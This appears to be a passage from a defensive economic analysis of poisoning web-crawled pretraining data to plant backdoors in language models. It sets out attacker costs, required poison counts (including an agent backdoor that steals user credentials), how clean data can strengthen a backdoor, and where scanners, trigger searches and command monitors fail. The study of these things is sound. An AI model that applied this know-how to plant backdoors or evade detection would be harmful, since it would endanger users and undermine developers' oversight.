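Suppose two developers each face a 1% chance of a serious backdoor, and the first $20,000 of defence halves that chance, following *S* = *v*/(1 + *z*/20,000). A backdoor would cost one developer $2.75 million, as much as training the largest Olmo 3 model. Its expected loss without defence is $27,500, and it should spend about $3,500 on defence. A backdoor would cost the other developer $100 million, so it should spend about $121,000, which would cut its risk from 1% to 0.14%.

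At the same 1% risk, checking every domain in a crawl for new owners would cost the smaller developer $27,000 or more, which is about as much as its entire expected loss. Having a 70-billion-parameter model read all the web text would cost $1.7 million, which would be within the 37% limit only for a developer with at least $460 million at stake.

The model also implies that developers should not always spend the most money on the most vulnerable data. If a developer can do little about anonymous comments on abandoned blogs, it may do better to drop them and spend the money on checking Wikipedia.

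### Raising the bill

Most defences lower the inclusion probability, and halving *p* only doubles the posting part of the bill. For the gibberish backdoor, this part rises from $63 to $126, which adds less than 2% to the total. For the agent backdoor, where posting is nearly the whole bill, the same change adds $126,000. The table applies three defences to both attacks:

| Defence | Assumed effect | Cost to the developer | Added to the gibberish bill | Added to the agent bill |
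|---|---|---|---|---|
| Having a 1-billion-parameter model read all web text | Catches 60% of poisoned documents | $24,000 | $95 | $189,000 |
| Keeping only text found in two successive copies of a page | Moderators have removed 30% of planted comments | Up to $2,250 per crawl | $27 | $54,000 |
| Discarding comments | Extractor misses one in ten | Close to zero | $570 | $1.1 million |

The 60% catch rate is an assumption, since no one has shown that a small model can catch that much poison in web text. Even at that rate, the filter would be a poor defence against the gibberish backdoor, because the attacker could offset $24,000 of filtering with $95 of extra comments.

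Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* models a contest in which the chance of failure depends on the defender's effort minus the attacker's, and the side with the lower ratio of cost to benefit wins. If the defender has the lower ratio, the attacker gives up and the defender does just enough to keep it away, but if the attacker does, the defender has to make the greatest effort it can. A developer who tries to outspend a 250-document attack with filters has the higher ratio unless the loss at stake is enormous.

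A developer can impose a delay that attackers can't shorten by spending more. Suppose it accepts text only from domains that have had the same owner for a year. An attacker who needs 50 domains pays only about $560 in registration fees, but has to choose them a year ahead, keep believable sites on them and risk the rule changing in the meantime. The rule must measure continuous ownership rather than the age of the domain, because an attacker can buy an old domain, and buyers on Dynadot's marketplace paid almost nothing extra for age.

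Requiring people to post under a verified name adds the risk of punishment. If an attacker faces a 5% chance of a $100,000 penalty, the expected penalty is $5,000, which is more than the other costs of the gibberish attack combined, and better software doesn't reduce it. However, criminals can use stolen identities, and government employees may have little to fear from foreign courts, so the rule works best against companies and hobbyists. It also shuts out honest people who need to stay anonymous. Nobody seems to have measured how much either rule would raise the cost of poisoning web data.

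Expensive checks may deter attacks even if a developer uses them only some of the time. *Clean-label Poisoning Attack and Defense Game for Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (2026) analyses a game in which an attacker and a defender each decide whether to act, and acting is costly for both. The paper considers a model trained jointly by many vehicles, but the reasoning also applies to web crawls. Suppose an attack succeeds 80% of the time without a check and 20% with one, and the attacker needs a 50% success rate to break even. Checking slightly more than half of all crawls would then make the attack unprofitable, provided the attacker can't predict which crawls will be checked.

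### The most uncertain inputs

For the gibberish backdoor, the price of posting matters much less than *q*. If moderators blocked 99% of comments, the attacker's cost would rise from $4,200 to about $10,400. But if *q* were 1% instead of 50%, the behaviour would have to be worth $416,000 instead of $8,300 for the attacker to break even.

Nobody has measured *q* for a commercial model. It combines the chances that a developer uses the crawl, that training teaches the behaviour, that post-training leaves it in place, and that nobody finds it before release. If each chance were 60%, *q* would be only about 13%.

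The biggest uncertainty for the agent backdoor is the number of documents required. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) planted a similar backdoor by fine-tuning a 4-billion-parameter model. Once the system date reached a chosen year, the agent sent the user's credentials to the attacker while carrying out the requested task. Across 161 training runs with varying numbers of poisoned and clean examples, the model never learned the backdoor from fewer than 750 poisoned examples, but often did from about 1,000 or more. As in the gibberish experiment, success depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data.

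If 1,000 documents were also enough in pretraining, the attacker would need about 25,000 comments, and the total cost would fall from $130,000 to less than $4,400. Those estimates are probably too low, because 2,500 documents had almost no effect when Hu and colleagues planted their agent backdoor in pretraining. If an agent backdoor requires 0.1% of a corpus the size of Dolma 3, the attacker would need 750 million comments, or about ten for every suitable page in a crawl.

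Luck also affects how well an attack works. In one of Pallakonda and colleagues' settings, four runs that differed only in their random seed had success rates ranging from 23% to 99.7%, so a well-executed attack could still fail.

### What a missed attack costs the developer

The surest way to repair a poisoned model is to remove the poison from its training data and train it again. For the largest Olmo 3 model, that would cost another $2.75 million. One pass through Dolma 3's mix would take about five weeks on 1,000 H100 chips at the training speed reported for that model.

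A developer who saved copies of the model during training could restart partway through. Souly and colleagues found that 100 poisoned documents were too few to plant the gibberish backdoor. If 250 poisoned documents were spread evenly through the corpus, the model would have seen about 100 of them 40% of the way through training. Restarting from that point would cost about $1.65 million, but the developer would have to know which documents to remove.

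Continuing to train on clean text costs much less, but the result is less certain. The 1,700 clean batches that slowly weakened the backdoors in Souly and colleagues' Pythia models equal about 1.2% of a full training run. For the largest Olmo 3 model, 1.2% of a full run would cost about $33,000. One backdoor faded faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 batches, so a developer can't know in advance how much extra training a model will need.

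Clean data can even strengthen a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told Qwen3-8B to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. An ordinary copy of the model fine-tuned on these lists alone never answered in German. They then mixed in 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. A copy trained on the mixture gave German answers to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

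The researchers suggest that the clean lists provide a contrast. When every example has both the task and the name, nothing in the data indicates which of the two goes with German, and the model mostly associates German with the task. Examples of the same task without the name shift that association to the name. Adding unrelated instructions weakened the backdoor instead. Poison made up several percent of the data in these experiments, so the effect may not occur at the far lower poison rates of pretraining. Still, a poisoned batch of documents may look harmless when someone tests it by training a model on it alone.

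Repair becomes much cheaper once the developer has identified the poisoned examples. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) describes a method that adjusts a model until it predicts those examples less well. For about 1,000 examples in a model that summarises text, this took 30 to 40 minutes on one graphics chip, which would cost less than $2 at the H100 price used above. But such methods can leave some of the poisoned behaviour in place. In an example from *RapidUn* (2025), a poisoned model filled its houseplant advice with science fiction. Several quick methods left spaceships or aliens in the answer, while full retraining and the paper's own method removed them.

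The harm done before anyone notices could therefore cost much more than the repair, and so could the search for the cause.

### Searching a finished model

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that works without prior knowledge of the trigger or the planted behaviour. Backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned examples, so the scanner prompts the model to reproduce pieces of its training data, then searches those pieces for strings that capture the model's attention and make its output unusually predictable. Part of a trigger is often enough to set off the backdoor, which makes the search easier. The scanner runs the model without training it, so it needs relatively little computing, although Microsoft doesn't say what a scan costs.

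According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 20%. The models had at most 14 billion parameters, and the scanner does worse when the trigger leads to varied output, such as insecure code.

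Triggers that depend on meaning are also harder to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind the scanner's first step on a backdoor that responded to obsessive enthusiasm about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts sampled from the model was related to the backdoor.

A developer who suspects a particular behaviour can try possible triggers one by one. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models to test such searches. They mixed the real trigger with about 24,000 random tokens, added each candidate to about 150 prompts, and ranked the candidates by how often they produced the behaviour. The real trigger came first in 14 of 28 tests, but a developer wouldn't know whether the real trigger was on their list.

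Such a search takes about 3.6 million prompts. At 100 tokens each, processing them with a 70-billion-parameter model would cost about $74, though generating the answers would cost more. But the same 24,000 tokens form 576 million ordered pairs, so searching for a two-token trigger would cost about $1.8 million, more than it would cost to restart the Olmo 3 training run partway through. A token search also fails when the trigger is a topic. One planted behaviour was hostility towards a particular person whenever that person came up. Hughes and colleagues point out that a defender who didn't already suspect that this person was the target would miss it.

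A developer can block an agent's harmful action without finding the backdoor. Hu and colleagues consider this more practical than relying on clean data because the agent has to issue a command whatever the trigger is. Pallakonda and colleagues built a monitor that checks each command before it runs. A small classifier screens all the commands, and a language model reads the conversation that led to the most suspicious ones. On 10,007 commands, the monitor caught every malicious one and wrongly flagged 1.73% of the harmless ones. It delayed each command by about half a second on average. All the malicious commands were the same, so the test doesn't show how well the monitor would catch others.

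If a service handled a million harmless commands a day and paid reviewers $15 an hour to spend one minute on each false alarm, the reviews would cost about $4,300 a day. In less than two years, the total would exceed the cost of retraining Olmo 3. The monitor would also stop malicious commands unrelated to training data, so only part of this cost should be counted as a defense against poisoning.

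### Who bears the cost

A developer pays for a filter once, no matter how many attackers there are. If 1,000 people try to poison the same corpus, a $24,000 filter costs $24 per attacker, while each attacker pays for their own campaign. This makes filtering a better investment if attacks become common.

Much of the existing protection comes from people who gain little from it, such as Wikipedia's volunteers and the owners of websites with comments. Varian distinguishes systems that depend on everyone's combined effort from those that are only as reliable as their least careful participant. Web comments resemble the second kind, since an attacker can avoid well-moderated sites and post on neglected ones. The reliability of such a system depends on the participant with the least to gain relative to the effort required, such as the owner of a neglected blog, who has no reason to spend time protecting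 an AI company's training data.

A shared list of poisoned domains would depend more on combined effort. In Varian's model of that case, whoever has the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work, and the others benefit for free. The total effort is also too low, because the contributor ignores the benefit to everyone else. Dataset maintainers who compute hashes for thousands of unknown users are in much the same position as that contributor.

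When security depends on combined effort, Varian would make the party that can prevent a failure most cheaply liable for the damage. For comments, that party is the developer. If site owners spent one minute a year on each of the 73 million suitable pages in a crawl, their time would be worth about $18 million at $15 an hour, whereas a developer can discard comments for almost nothing. When security depends on the weakest link, Varian favours a negligence rule, under which a party pays only if it fell short of a set standard of care. For URL-list datasets, that standard might require maintainers to publish hashes and users to check them.

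Users can also lose money or data to a poisoned model. *Investing in Cybersecurity* describes an extension of the Gordon-Loeb model that counts other people's losses as well as the organisation's. If users lose nine dollars for every dollar the developer loses, the most the developer should spend, from society's point of view, is ten times what its own losses would justify.

Open-data developers are more exposed than large companies because they have smaller budgets and anyone can test poison against their published recipes. But openness also lets outside researchers search the corpus at their own expense.

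Smaller languages are also more exposed to attack, and a language model for one of them may earn too little to pay for a filter designed for that language. Under the Gordon-Loeb model, the optimal spending on defense would then be very low, even if the language model's users had no good alternative.

### The attacker's advantage and its limits

The argument that attackers have the advantage is mainly about scale. A corpus ten times larger costs ten times as much to filter, but an attacker may still need only 250 documents to plant the gibberish backdoor. Attackers can also keep trying until they succeed once, so a developer has to stop every serious attempt.

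Souly and colleagues point to an advantage for the defender, who can inspect both the data and the model after the attacker has chosen the poison. The attacker can't revise the archived copy of a crawled page, and the defender may later scan it with a tool that didn't exist when the attacker wrote it.

An attack also costs much more than the domains or comments it uses. The 6,300 comments for the gibberish backdoor cost $63, but labour and software raise the total to about $4,200. The expected penalty from the identity example would add $5,000. If only one campaign in ten succeeds, each success costs about $92,000. If the attacker also has to wait a year for the result and could have earned 30% on the money elsewhere, the behaviour must be worth about $119,000 to justify the attack, nearly 1,900 times the cost of the comments. These inputs are assumptions, but none is extreme.

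This reply is strongest against people who want to make money. A hobbyist may enjoy the work and not count the labour as a cost. A government can wait for years and may not fear a penalty, which brings its price per success down to about $42,000, roughly a third of what the developer with $100 million at stake in the earlier example should spend on defence. A government could easily afford to plant a backdoor that produces gibberish, but it would have little reason to. It would more likely want a backdoor in an agent that runs commands, which took 2,000 times as many documents in the only pretraining experiment that has produced one.
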